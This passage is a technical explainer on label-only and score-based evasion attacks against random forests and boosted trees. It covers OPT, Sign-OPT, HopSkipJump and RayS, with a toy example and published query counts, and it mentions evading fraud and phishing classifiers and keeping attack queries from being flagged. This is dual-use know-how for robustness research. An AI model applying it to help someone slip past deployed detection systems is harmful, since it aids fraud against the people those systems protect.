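# Black-box and label-only evasion attacks on tree-based classifiers

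## What does an attacker see when querying a tree ensemble?

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier just enough that the classifier assigns it a different label. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks, whose output varies smoothly with the input, so an attacker who knows the network can compute which small change is most effective. Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees, lack this smoothness. The main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are widely used. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank whose model approves or refuses loans, where one extra month of work seniority on an applicant's record may change the decision. It also mentions scammers who need to get many new domain names past the models that registries use to flag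 likely phishing sites and fake shops.

The attacker usually cannot look inside the model, so they can only send inputs and read the answers. Each input and its answer make up a query, and an attack that relies only on queries is called a black-box attack.

### From a single tree to boxes

A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests. Each internal node holds one feature j and one threshold η. If x_j ≤ η, the input goes to the left child, otherwise to the right, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output value. An example tree in *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, classifies iris flowers by petal width. It assigns class 0 to widths up to 0.80 cm, class 1 to widths above that and up to 1.75 cm, and class 2 to anything wider. Flowers with petals 0.9 cm and 1.7 cm wide therefore get the same answer, while a step from 1.75 to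 1.76 cm changes it. Predicted probabilities also change only in steps, because they are the fractions of training samples of each class in the leaf, which are the same for every input that reaches it.

A random forest trains each tree on a random draw of the samples and features and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their leaf values. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the sum s to a probability. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) treats both kinds as a sum of trees, f(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_K(x), whose sign is the predicted label. Dividing the sum by the number of trees gives an average with the same sign, so the difference between the two kinds matters little to an attacker on a two-class problem.

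Each leaf corresponds to a region of input space with sides parallel to the axes, because every split on the path to the leaf compares one feature with a threshold. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, write this region as (l₁, r₁] × … × (l_d, r_d], where every bound is either a threshold from the path or infinite. The output of an ensemble of K trees depends on which leaf an input reaches in each tree, so the regions that matter are the overlaps of K leaf regions, one per tree, which also have axis-parallel sides. Here, "box" means one of these overlaps, within which the output is constant because each tree sends every input to the same leaf.

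K trees of N leaves each can produce up to N^K boxes, one for each combination of leaves. Twenty trees of eight leaves give up to 8²⁰, about 10¹⁸, though many combinations are empty because one leaf requires a small value of some feature and another requires a large one. The output is constant within each box, but averaging over many trees makes the steps between boxes smaller. This is why a forest of 200 trees in teaching material from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, looks far smoother than a single tree of the same depth.

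A tree ensemble's output is a step function, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. Inside a box, a small enough change to the input leaves every tree at the same leaf, and the gradient is zero. On the face between two boxes, the output may jump, and where it does, the gradient does not exist. The faces have no volume, so a randomly chosen point has gradient zero with probability one. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) say more bluntly in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that these functions have no gradient. Whether the gradient is zero or missing, it does not show the attacker which way to move. Estimating it by making tiny changes to the input and comparing scores also gives zero, because every tree stays at the same leaf.

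### A toy ensemble

Two features and two trees are enough to show most of what follows. Tree A returns +1 if feature 1 lies in (1, 2] and −1 otherwise. Tree B does the same for feature 2. The ensemble adds the two outputs and a constant of −1, and the sign of the sum is the label. Each tree has two thresholds, 1 and 2, and three leaves, which makes nine boxes:

| | feature 2 ≤ 1 | 1 < feature 2 ≤ 2 | feature 2 > 2 |
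|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 ≤ 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 < feature 1 ≤ 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| feature 1 > 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The attacked input, (0, 0), is in the top left box, which has sum −3 and a negative label. Only the middle box has a positive label. To reach it, the attacker has to move both features past 1 without moving either past 2.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an altered input that is close to the original and gets a different label. Researchers pose the search for one in two ways. Cascioli and colleagues fix a maximum distance beforehand and ask whether any point within it flips a prediction that was correct to begin with. Kantchelian and colleagues ask instead for the nearest point with a different label. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where x₀ is the original input and y₀ its predicted label, the size of that smallest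 change is

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x₀ + δ) ≠ y₀.

The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to x₀ that changes the model's predicted label. The larger it is, the more robust the model is at x₀. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks one particular new label. With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one other label.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of feature changes δ₁, …, δ_d into one number:

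- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δ_i|.

The choice of norm affects which adversarial examples count as good. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, minimising ℓ1 tends to favour changes confined to a few features, minimising ℓ2 tends to favour small changes that are less concentrated, and minimising ℓ∞ tends to spread the change evenly and keep the largest change to any feature as small as possible. If features can only be 0 or 1, ℓ∞ cannot distinguish between adversarial examples, because every change has size 1.

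In the toy ensemble, the best attack under all three norms is to move each feature by just over 1. The size of this change is about 1 in ℓ∞, √2 ≈ 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. Moving each by exactly 1 fails because the interval (1, 2] excludes 1. The point (1, 1) still has sum −3, while (1.001, 1.001) has sum +1. There is therefore no smallest successful change, only a limit that the attacker can approach as closely as numerical precision allows.

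Norms are a better measure of change for images than for tabular data, which tree ensembles mostly work on. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out that changes with a small norm often make a record invalid. For example, a categorical feature such as a network protocol usually enters the model as several columns, exactly one of which holds a 1. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers may set two of them to 1, or none. Their evaluation tool, AURORA, combines Euclidean distance on the numerical columns with a count of changed categorical entries, and gives less weight to successes that rely on impossible or implausible records. Papers on attacking tree ensembles still mostly report the ℓp size of the change, and a small size doesn't guarantee that a person could submit the altered record.

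### Three levels of access

The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides attackers by what they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing about it but can query it, and gray-box attackers fall in between. A gray-box attacker might know the type of model or the features but not the parameters. Black-box evasion attacks also differ in what a query returns. A score-based attack gets the model's probability or margin (the sum before thresholding). A label-only attack, also called "hard-label" or "decision-based", gets only the predicted class.

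White-box access to a tree ensemble gives the attacker its thresholds and leaf values, which are as useful here as the gradient is against a neural network. They turn the attack into a search over a finite set of boxes. In the toy ensemble, the white-box attacker reads off the thresholds 1 and 2 for each feature, adds up the leaf values in each of the nine boxes, finds the only positive one and computes its distance from (0, 0) one feature at a time, all without making a query. A large ensemble has too many boxes to list, and finding the exact minimum distance is NP-complete, but the attacker still knows every threshold where the score can change.

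The score attacker first queries (0, 0) and gets −3, then queries (1.5, 0) and gets −1. The label has not changed, but the attacker now knows that raising feature 1 helps. Raising feature 2 as well, to (1.5, 1.5), gives +1, and the attack succeeds. If the service passes the sum through a sigmoid, it returns 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73 instead, which carry the same information. The attacker was lucky to choose 1.5, because a query at (2.5, 0) overshoots the interval and returns −3 again, as though feature 1 did not matter.

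An attacker who sees only labels learns much less from the same exploration. The labels at (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) are all negative, as is the label at every other point that changes a single feature, however large the change. The attacker therefore can't tell that the second and third queries each had one of the two features in the right range. The label flips only inside the middle box, and a straight line from (0, 0) passes through that box only if the ratio of its two feature changes lies between 1/2 and 2. About 37 of the 360 degrees of possible directions meet this condition, so an attacker who picks a direction at random has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing a positive label.

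### Who has which access

The model's owner and the evaluators the owner lets in have white-box access, and sometimes customers do too. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five machine-learning services and frameworks. BigML and PredictionIO let users download a trained model, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft only let users query it. All except PredictionIO returned confidence scores along with the label. Those offerings are a decade old, but NIST also describes cloud-hosted models as returning labels or confidences in response to queries.

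Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue instead that scores are rarely accessible in real applications, which is their main reason for studying attacks that use only the final decision. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different people. A business that pays for predictions often gets a probability with each one, while a loan applicant, a spammer or the owner of a blocked account learns only the decision. Most attacks also assume that the attacker can set each feature directly, which these outsiders cannot do. Tramèr and colleagues call such queries indirect because the attacker submits an email or a file, and a feature extractor that the attacker may not know turns it into numbers.

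An attacker's level of access can also change. In an experiment on BigML, Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to reconstruct a decision tree trained on German credit data, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. The confidence values were nearly unique to each leaf, so they could tell the leaves apart and discover the paths one by one. This worked on a single tree, where each answer comes from one leaf, but an ensemble sums leaf values from all its trees, which makes each leaf's contribution much harder to recover.

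### Why everyone counts queries

Papers on black-box attacks measure efficiency mainly by the number of queries, partly because queries can cost money, though this is seldom a strong reason. In 2016, Google charged model users at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML charged between $0.10 and $5. Cheng and colleagues needed up to 30,000 queries to attack a gradient-boosted model using only its labels, which would have cost $15 at Google's minimum price. Time would have been a slightly bigger obstacle. BigML took about half a second per answer, so 30,000 queries sent one after another would have taken over four hours.

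The real obstacle is that somebody may notice. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, observe that a security system treats queries unequally. An input that it classifies as harmless costs the sender next to nothing, while one that it flags as bad can lead to throttling, suspension or a ban. They write the attacker's bill as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

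with c_flagged much larger than c₀. If the negative label in the toy ensemble means "fraud", then three of the four label queries at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) raise an alarm. Real attacks fare no better. On an image classifier, Debenedetti and colleagues found that between 50% and 84% of the queries of existing label-only attacks came back with the very class that the attacker wanted to escape. They built variants that exchange flagged queries for harmless ones, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any ratio between the two costs. A bare query count therefore understates the difficulty of attacking a monitored system, and two attacks with the same count may carry very different risks for the person who runs them.

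Evaluators who own the model face no query fees or bans, but they still count queries because each one requires a pass through the ensemble. Many of them use black-box attacks even though they could read the trees, because these attacks need no gradient and run unchanged on any classifier. AURORA, which its developers tested on a boosted-tree model for detecting network intrusions, favours black-box methods for this reason. The black-box attacks that Zhang and colleagues list use between 100 and 632 model evaluations per iteration, compared with about one for their own white-box method.

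### What a successful attack proves

The query budget also affects the measured robustness. Cheng and colleagues ran their label-only attack on one neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.188 after about 23,000 queries, 1.049 after about 52,000 and 1.011 after about 126,000. An established white-box attack on the same network found 0.992, which may still be above the true minimum.

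An adversarial example at distance r proves that the minimal adversarial perturbation is no larger than r, since a single query can confirm the flipped label. It does not prove that no closer example exists. A label-only attacker who stops at (1.5, 1.5) in the toy ensemble has shown that the ℓ∞ robustness at (0, 0) is at most 1.5, but the true value is 1. An attacker who varies one feature at a time finds no adversarial example and so establishes no upper bound, but this failure could easily be mistaken for robustness. Brendel and colleagues blame weak attacks for premature claims that neural networks had become robust, and NIST describes a history of defences that passed tests against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

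A lower bound on r* has to come from verification, which uses the trees themselves to prove that no label change is possible within some distance. If an attack has also succeeded, r* lies between the verified distance and the distance at which the attack changed the label.

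## How can bare labels be turned into a continuous search over directions?

A label-only attacker learns nothing from small steps around the original input, because the label doesn't change there. Attackers instead start from a point the model already misclassifies, however distant, and work back towards the original. The Boundary Attack (Brendel et al., 2017) does this with a random walk. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues replaced the walk with an optimisation over directions, called OPT, and tested it on boosted trees.

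### The Boundary Attack

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from random noise. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel uniformly from its permitted range and reject draws that the model still assigns to the original class. In a targeted attack, they start from a real example of the target class.

The attack then repeats two moves. First, the attacker moves sideways by drawing a random Gaussian vector, scaling it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and projecting the resulting point onto the sphere around the original, which keeps the distance the same. If the model still gives a wrong label there, the attacker takes a small step straight towards the original and queries again. If either move brings back the original label, the attacker returns to the last misclassified point.

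The attacker adapts both step lengths to the shape of the boundary. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should land on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary bends within the length of one move, so the attacker shortens the sideways step. The attacker also shortens the inward step when too many inward moves fail, and the attack ends when this step becomes negligible.

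Suppose the walk in the toy ensemble has reached (1.59, 1.01), just inside the lower edge of the positive box. A sideways move in one direction pushes feature 2 below 1, so the attacker must reject it. A move in the other direction raises feature 2 and makes room for another inward step. With two features, half of the moves therefore help. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image, only about 3% of a random step's length, on average, points along any one useful direction. The attacker also can't tell how good an accepted move was, and a rejected move uses a query without improving the adversarial example.

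The Boundary Attack therefore needs many queries. On ResNet-50, a neural network for classifying photographs, it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images. The Carlini & Wagner attack, a standard white-box attack on neural networks, needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradients. The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of the gradient-based attacks, although Cheng and colleagues point out that the comparison ran Carlini & Wagner with only one setting of its main parameter. Many of the Boundary Attack's queries go into the final refinement, and Brendel and colleagues needed far fewer to make the change almost invisible.

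### A distance for every direction

OPT changes the quantity that the attacker minimises. For a direction θ, Cheng and colleagues define the boundary distance as

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x₀ + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀ }.

g(θ) is the distance from the original input x₀ to the first misclassified point along θ. Dividing θ by its norm ‖θ‖ makes g depend only on the direction of θ. In a targeted attack, g(θ) is instead the distance to the first point that the model labels as the target class. The attacker searches for the direction with the smallest g and uses the point where that line crosses the decision boundary as the adversarial example.

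The reformulation loses nothing. Every adversarial example lies in some direction from x₀, so the smallest g over all directions equals the minimal adversarial perturbation. The gain is that g takes real values, while the label only jumps between classes. In the toy ensemble, with angles measured from the feature 1 axis, three directions give:

| Direction | Where the line reaches the positive box | g(θ) |
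|---|---|---|
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | 2 |
| 45° | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | 2 |

At 30°, feature 2 grows by half a unit for each unit travelled, so it reaches 1 at a distance of 2. Labels queried at a distance of 1 would be negative in all three directions, but the three values of g show that 45° is the best. Below about 27° and above about 63°, the line misses the positive box, so g is infinite.

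### Measuring g with labels

The attacker has no formula for g but can measure it. For the first measurement, Cheng and colleagues take an example x from another class and search along the line from x₀ to x. They query at regular intervals until the label changes, which happens at x at the latest. The boundary then lies between the last two points queried. A binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats until the interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance.

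Suppose x is (1.9, 1.2), which lies in the positive box of the toy ensemble at an angle of 32.3°. With a coarse step of 0.5, the labels at distances 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are negative and the label at 2 is positive. The binary search between 1.5 and 2 gets a negative label at 1.75 and a positive one at 1.875. After six halvings, the interval is shorter than 0.01 and contains the true boundary distance, 1.873.

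The coarse search is necessary because a line can cross the boundary more than once. At 32.3°, the line enters the positive box but leaves it again at a distance of 2.37. An attacker who queried only at distances 1.5 and 3 would get the negative label both times and conclude that the line never meets the box. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) also note in *Sign-OPT*, a follow-up to OPT, that binary search alone works only in a small local region.

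Cheng and colleagues' ICLR 2019 version of OPT chooses its starting direction more carefully. It draws 100 random directions, measures g along each and starts from the one with the smallest value. In the toy ensemble, about ten of the 100 would reach the positive box.

Later measurements take fewer queries because each new direction differs only slightly from one whose boundary distance, v, the attacker already knows. The attacker queries the new direction at distance v. If the classifier returns the original label, the attacker increases the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. Otherwise, they reduce it by 1% at a time until the original label returns. Binary search then narrows the last 1% interval. The procedure returns the outer end of the narrowed interval, where the attacker has seen the wrong label, so every measurement also yields an adversarial example.

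### Choosing the next direction

Zeroth-order optimisation needs only such measured values. OPT uses a randomised method from Nesterov and Spokoiny that nudges θ along a random Gaussian vector u and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u,

with β = 0.005. If the nudge lengthens the boundary distance, ĝ points along u. If it shortens the distance, ĝ points the opposite way. The attacker updates θ to θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size, and so moves towards shorter distances in both cases. Cheng and colleagues found that this worked better in practice than changing one coordinate at a time.

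The toy direction at 32.3° is θ = (0.845, 0.534), and u is set to (0, 1) to keep the arithmetic simple. The nudge changes θ to (0.845, 0.539) and the boundary distance from 1.8727 to 1.8603. Dividing the change in distance by the nudge size, 0.005, gives −2.48, so ĝ = (0, −2.48). The update therefore raises the second component of θ, which correctly turns the line towards 45°.

The attacker must also choose how far to turn the direction. A step size of 0.4 gives θ = (0.845, 1.526), an angle of 61°, where the boundary distance is 2.06, which is worse than before. Halving the step size to 0.2 gives an angle of about 51° and a distance of 1.58. OPT adjusts the step size with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until g improves sufficiently. The search uses extra queries, but it makes the attack more stable and saves the attacker from tuning the step size by hand.

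With hundreds of features, an estimate from a single random vector is very noisy, so OPT averages the estimates from 20. Cheng and colleagues tested other numbers of vectors on a neural network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With one vector per iteration, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 2.05 after about 9,800 queries. It was 1.055 with five vectors after 59,900 queries, and 1.010 with 25 after 146,500. These runs ended at different query counts, so they don't show which number of vectors is best for a fixed query budget. In the main experiment, though, 20 vectors gave a slightly smaller perturbation than five, with fewer queries.

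### What one iteration costs

Each iteration measures g in 20 nudged directions and reuses g(θ) from the previous iteration. A measurement takes at least two queries to bracket the boundary, plus one for each halving of the interval. At a distance of 1.87, the 1% interval is 0.019 wide. It takes five halvings to narrow this to 0.001 and eleven to narrow it to 0.00001. One measurement therefore takes about 7 to 13 queries, and one iteration takes about 140 to 260, not counting the line search.

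*DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) gives four to eight queries for a good approximation of g. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng and colleagues) gives tens, but avoids most of them by finding only the sign of each difference, which takes a single query. The number depends heavily on the tolerance, which an attacker cannot loosen very far. The two distances in the toy calculation differed by 0.0124, so an error of 0.01 in either would have made the estimate nearly worthless. At these rates, 30,000 queries allow perhaps one or two hundred changes of direction.

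### The convergence theorem

The Boundary Attack was published without a convergence guarantee. For OPT, Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the number of iterations, assuming that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient. Such a gradient changes by at most a constant L₁ times the distance moved, which rules out jumps and corners in g. The ICLR version also states the assumption that g has a finite minimum.

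Let d be the number of features and δ a target for the length of the gradient (not the perturbation itself, for which the symbol stood earlier). If β is at most δ/(d·L₁) and the error in each measurement of g is of order βδ², then the attack needs at most on the order of

d/δ²

iterations to bring the average expected value of ‖∇g(θ)‖² down to δ². Halving δ therefore quadruples the bound. The theorem counts iterations rather than queries, but the extra precision is cheap, because the number of binary search steps grows only logarithmically. If g is continuous with a bounded slope but has corners, the bound rises to order d²/δ³.

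A small gradient means slight changes of direction barely affect the boundary distance. The attack may have found the best direction, or only one that is better than its neighbours. The theorem does not limit how far the resulting adversarial example is from the minimum.

The experiments also don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because they keep β at 0.005, whereas the theorem requires β to shrink as the number of features grows. For an image of 784 pixels, a β of 0.005 satisfies the condition only if δ is at least 3.9 times L₁, which is a weak guarantee unless g curves very little. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for tree ensembles. Even in the toy ensemble, g has a corner at its minimum, at 45°.

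### OPT against the random walk

On neural networks, OPT's advantage over the Boundary Attack is largest when queries are scarce. On the MNIST network, the Boundary Attack reached an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.122 after about 60,000 queries and 1.109 after 143,000, still above the 1.049 that OPT had reached by 52,000. The *Sign-OPT* experiments of Cheng and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of queries. After 8,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the perturbation was 2.84 for the Boundary Attack and 0.43 for OPT.

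The gap narrows with larger images and budgets. After 160,000 queries on ResNet-50, the average distance was 4.62 for the Boundary Attack and 4.27 for OPT, but the Boundary Attack had brought more images within a distance of 3 (41.6% against 34%). It also did better in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with 0.221 against 0.237 after about 140,000 queries each. OPT's lasting contribution is arguably the function g, which later attacks such as *Sign-OPT* and *DeltaBound* minimise by other means. Researchers are still looking for faster ways to search over directions, as in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025).

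### Results on boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues also ran OPT on two gradient-boosted models, which they trained with LightGBM, a widely used boosting library. One recognised MNIST digits with 98.09% accuracy, close to the 99.5% of their neural network. The other worked on HIGGS, a two-class physics dataset, and reached an AUC of 0.8457, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. According to the ICLR version, the MNIST model had 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each, and the HIGGS model had 255 trees with up to 500 leaves. The attack results are the same in both versions:

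| HIGGS: queries | HIGGS: mean ℓ2 | MNIST: queries | MNIST: mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.346 | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| 11,139 | 0.218 | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| 29,598 | 0.170 | 32,230 | 0.551 |

These changes are small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.551 corresponds to changing one pixel by a little over half its range, or all 784 pixels by 2% each. It is also well below the 1.011 that OPT reached on the MNIST neural network after 126,000 queries. The boosted model therefore looks easier to fool, but both figures are upper bounds, so they don't establish which model is more robust. Kantchelian and colleagues had already evaded boosted trees in 2015 with white-box access, and OPT showed that it could be done with labels alone, although Cheng and colleagues describe their result as the first to uncover the vulnerability of these models.

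A larger query budget helped more on HIGGS than on MNIST. On HIGGS, the last 18,500 queries reduced the average perturbation by 22%, so the attack was still improving when it stopped, and the true minimum is probably well below 0.170. On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries reduced it by only 1.3%, from 0.558 to 0.551. Either the attack was close to the smallest possible perturbation, or it had found directions that were better only than nearby ones.

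The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include the exact minimum distortion for comparison. For neural networks, the paper gives Carlini & Wagner results as a reference, but that attack needs gradients and cannot run on trees. Kantchelian and colleagues had already published a method for computing the exact minimum on a tree ensemble, and solving even a few inputs that way would have shown how much further the distortion could have been reduced. The paper also reports no Boundary Attack results on the boosted models, so its evidence that OPT beats that random walk comes entirely from neural networks.

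A small test by Rossi shows how much the choice of attack can matter on trees. He used 86 records from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and allowed 500 queries per record. His attack tries random changes to the current direction and keeps those that reduce g by a required factor. On a random forest, its average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.19 or 0.28, depending on its settings, compared with 0.62 for HopSkipJump, another label-only attack. On gradient-boosted trees the difference was smaller, with 0.51 or 0.58 compared with 0.67.

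## How do sign-based methods save queries?

OPT spends most of its queries measuring how much each nudge changes the boundary distance. Checking only whether a nudge helped takes a single query. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, two attacks from 2019, combine many of these results to estimate the best way to move. Later attacks use the same kind of query to accept or discard whole directions.

### One query per direction

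OPT's first query in a nudged direction, at the current boundary distance, already shows whether the boundary has come nearer. The remaining 6 to 12 only establish by how much. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng and colleagues stop after the first query. For a direction θ with known boundary distance g(θ) and a random vector u, they set

sign(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) = +1 if the model returns the original label at distance g(θ) along θ + βu, and −1 otherwise.

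Suppose the attacker of the toy ensemble is searching at 30°, where the boundary distance is 2. A query at 32° and distance 2 lands on (1.70, 1.06), inside the positive box. This flips the label, so the boundary in that direction is closer than 2 (the true distance is 1.89). A query at 28° and the same distance lands on (1.77, 0.94), where feature 2 is too small, so the label stays the same. The attacker should therefore turn towards larger angles. A query at 44° and distance 2 would also flip the label, although the boundary distance at that angle is only 1.44.

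A flipped label proves that the new boundary distance is no larger than the old one, but an original label does not prove that it is larger, because a line can cross the boundary more than once. This matters for tree ensembles, where a line can pass through a thin box.

Sign-OPT draws Q random vectors, queries once for each, and averages them with their signs:

ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign(g(θ + βu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q, for q = 1, …, Q.

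The attacker averages the vectors after reversing those that shorten the boundary distance. Every term then points partly towards longer distances, while the other components are random and largely cancel. The attacker moves θ against ĝ, choosing the step size with OPT's line search, and measures the new g(θ) by binary search. Each iteration therefore needs one full measurement plus those in the line search, whereas OPT needs 20 more to estimate the gradient.

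Cheng and colleagues use Q = 200. With 200 queries, OPT could measure the boundary distance in about 20 directions, at about ten queries per measurement, while Sign-OPT gets the sign of the change in 200 directions. If g is close to linear around θ and the input has 784 features, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is typically about 0.16 for 20 exact differences and 0.37 for 200 signs. It would be 0.45 for 200 exact differences, but these would require about 2,000 queries. The signs lose the gradient's length but keep most of the information about its direction, and the line search makes up for the missing length.

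In tests on image networks, the choice of Q did not affect the attack's final perturbation size. Small values made the estimates noisy and slowed convergence, while large values required more queries per estimate. A more elaborate variant, SVM-OPT, looks for the shortest vector that agrees with all the signs, which is the same problem as training a support vector machine. It performed about as well as the plain average.

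### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem for Sign-OPT makes three assumptions. As in OPT's theorem, the gradient of g must be Lipschitz-continuous. Its length must also stay below some constant, and the noise in the gradient estimates must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. If the nudge β shrinks in proportion to 1/(dT) and the step size in proportion to 1/(Q√(dT)), where d is the number of features and T the number of iterations, then the expected length of the gradient is at most of order

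√d/√T + d/√Q.

More iterations reduce only the first term. Halving the second term, d/√Q, takes four times as many queries per iteration. For 784 pixels and 200 queries, it is about 55 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient approaches zero at the setting used in the experiments. The theorem's smoothness assumption is as doubtful for tree ensembles as OPT's is.

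The evidence for Sign-OPT is mainly experimental. On the MNIST network, its average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.54 after 4,000 queries, smaller than the 1.76 that OPT reached after 14,000. On ResNet-50, it was 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT. After 160,000 queries, it had fallen to 1.21, below the 1.51 of the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack. Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs five to ten times fewer queries overall.

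### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use one-query answers to improve the Boundary Attack. The random walk discards a sideways move that brings back the original label, although the failure also shows where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses successes and failures alike to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attacker starts from a misclassified point, which may be the original image blended with just enough noise to change the label, and repeats four steps:

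1. Binary search along the line to the original input, stopping just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Draw random unit vectors u_b, move a short distance δ from the boundary point along each, and query. Give each vector the weight +1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if it returns the original label. The weighted average of the vectors estimates the normal, pointing into the misclassified region.
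3. Step from the boundary point along this estimate. The first step length to try in iteration t is the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new point is misclassified.
4. Project the new point back onto the boundary with another binary search towards the original, which also serves as the first step of the next iteration.

For images of 784 pixels, the ℓ2 version needs about 15 queries for each binary search. The second step uses 100√t queries in iteration t, so that the estimates become more accurate as the attack progresses. A budget of 25,000 queries allows about 50 iterations.

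In the toy ensemble, a binary search from (1.9, 1.2) towards the origin stops at about (1.58, 1), on the lower edge of the positive box, at a distance of 1.87. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance divided by the number of features, which here is almost the width of the box, so suppose the attacker uses shorter moves. A move then changes the label exactly when it raises feature 2, so the average points almost straight up. A step of 1.87 overshoots the box, but half of it leads to (1.58, 1.94), which is inside. Projecting back gives (1, 1.22), on the left edge, at a distance of 1.58. The next iteration steps to the right and jumps across the corner at (1, 1), where the distance is smallest. It ends at (1.27, 1), at a distance of 1.62, slightly worse than before.

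The binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, which skews the estimate. It ends slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the short moves stay there. If 70 out of 100 do, the average weight is 0.4 instead of zero. Chen and colleagues subtract this average from every weight, which reduces the variance of the estimate when the split is very uneven.

They also prove that the attack converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, but only for a version that uses the exact gradient. The theorem requires a score function that is twice differentiable and has a non-zero gradient on the boundary. A tree ensemble's score is piecewise constant, so it meets neither condition. The estimate in step 2 requires neither, because it uses only labels. On the face of a box, it points roughly along the feature whose threshold forms that face.

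After 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.56, compared with 2.07 for OPT and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. By 20,000 queries the gap had narrowed, with medians of 0.13 for HopSkipJump, 0.29 for OPT and 0.27 for the Boundary Attack.

### How the two estimates differ

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both multiply random vectors by +1 or −1 and average them, using one query per vector. Sign-OPT keeps the distance from the original input fixed and changes the direction, so its queries lie on a sphere around the original. HopSkipJump instead queries points on a small sphere around the current boundary point, so their distances from the original vary.

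Cheng and colleagues call HopSkipJump's estimate one-point, because each term depends on a single label, and the estimate in their own method, Sign-OPT, two-point, because it compares g(θ + βu) with g(θ). They argue that the one-point estimate has a larger variance, so HopSkipJump succeeds sooner but ends with a larger perturbation. The experiment in their appendix supports this only weakly. In ℓ2 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the two methods needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at the start, but Sign-OPT caught up and in some cases found a smaller perturbation. Cheng and colleagues also say in the appendix that HopSkipJump has no convergence-rate analysis, overlooking the rate that Chen and colleagues prove for the exact-gradient version.

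### Searching over signs

Changing every feature by 0.05 gives the same ℓ∞ distance as changing one feature by 0.05, so an attacker can move every feature by the full amount and decide only whether to raise or lower it. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) restricts the search to such directions, which are vectors of +1s and −1s. With d features, this is a finite set of 2^d directions, and the attacker needs no gradient estimate or step size to search it.

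RayS starts with a direction vector of all +1s. It flips the signs for a block of features and queries the model at the best distance so far along the new direction. If the model returns the original label, the attacker discards the flip after this one query. If the model misclassifies the point, the attacker keeps the flip and uses binary search to measure the new, smaller distance. The first block is the whole image, followed by halves, quarters and so on, down to single features. Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the method that flips one sign at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, though flipping two or more signs together may still improve it.

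They compared four label-only attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The percentages are the shares of images on which each attack found an adversarial example within the allowed ℓ∞ distance:

| Attack | MNIST (0.3) | CIFAR-10 (0.031) | ResNet-50 (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20.9% | 31.0% | 14.2% |
| Sign-OPT | 62.8% | 60.1% | 36.0% |
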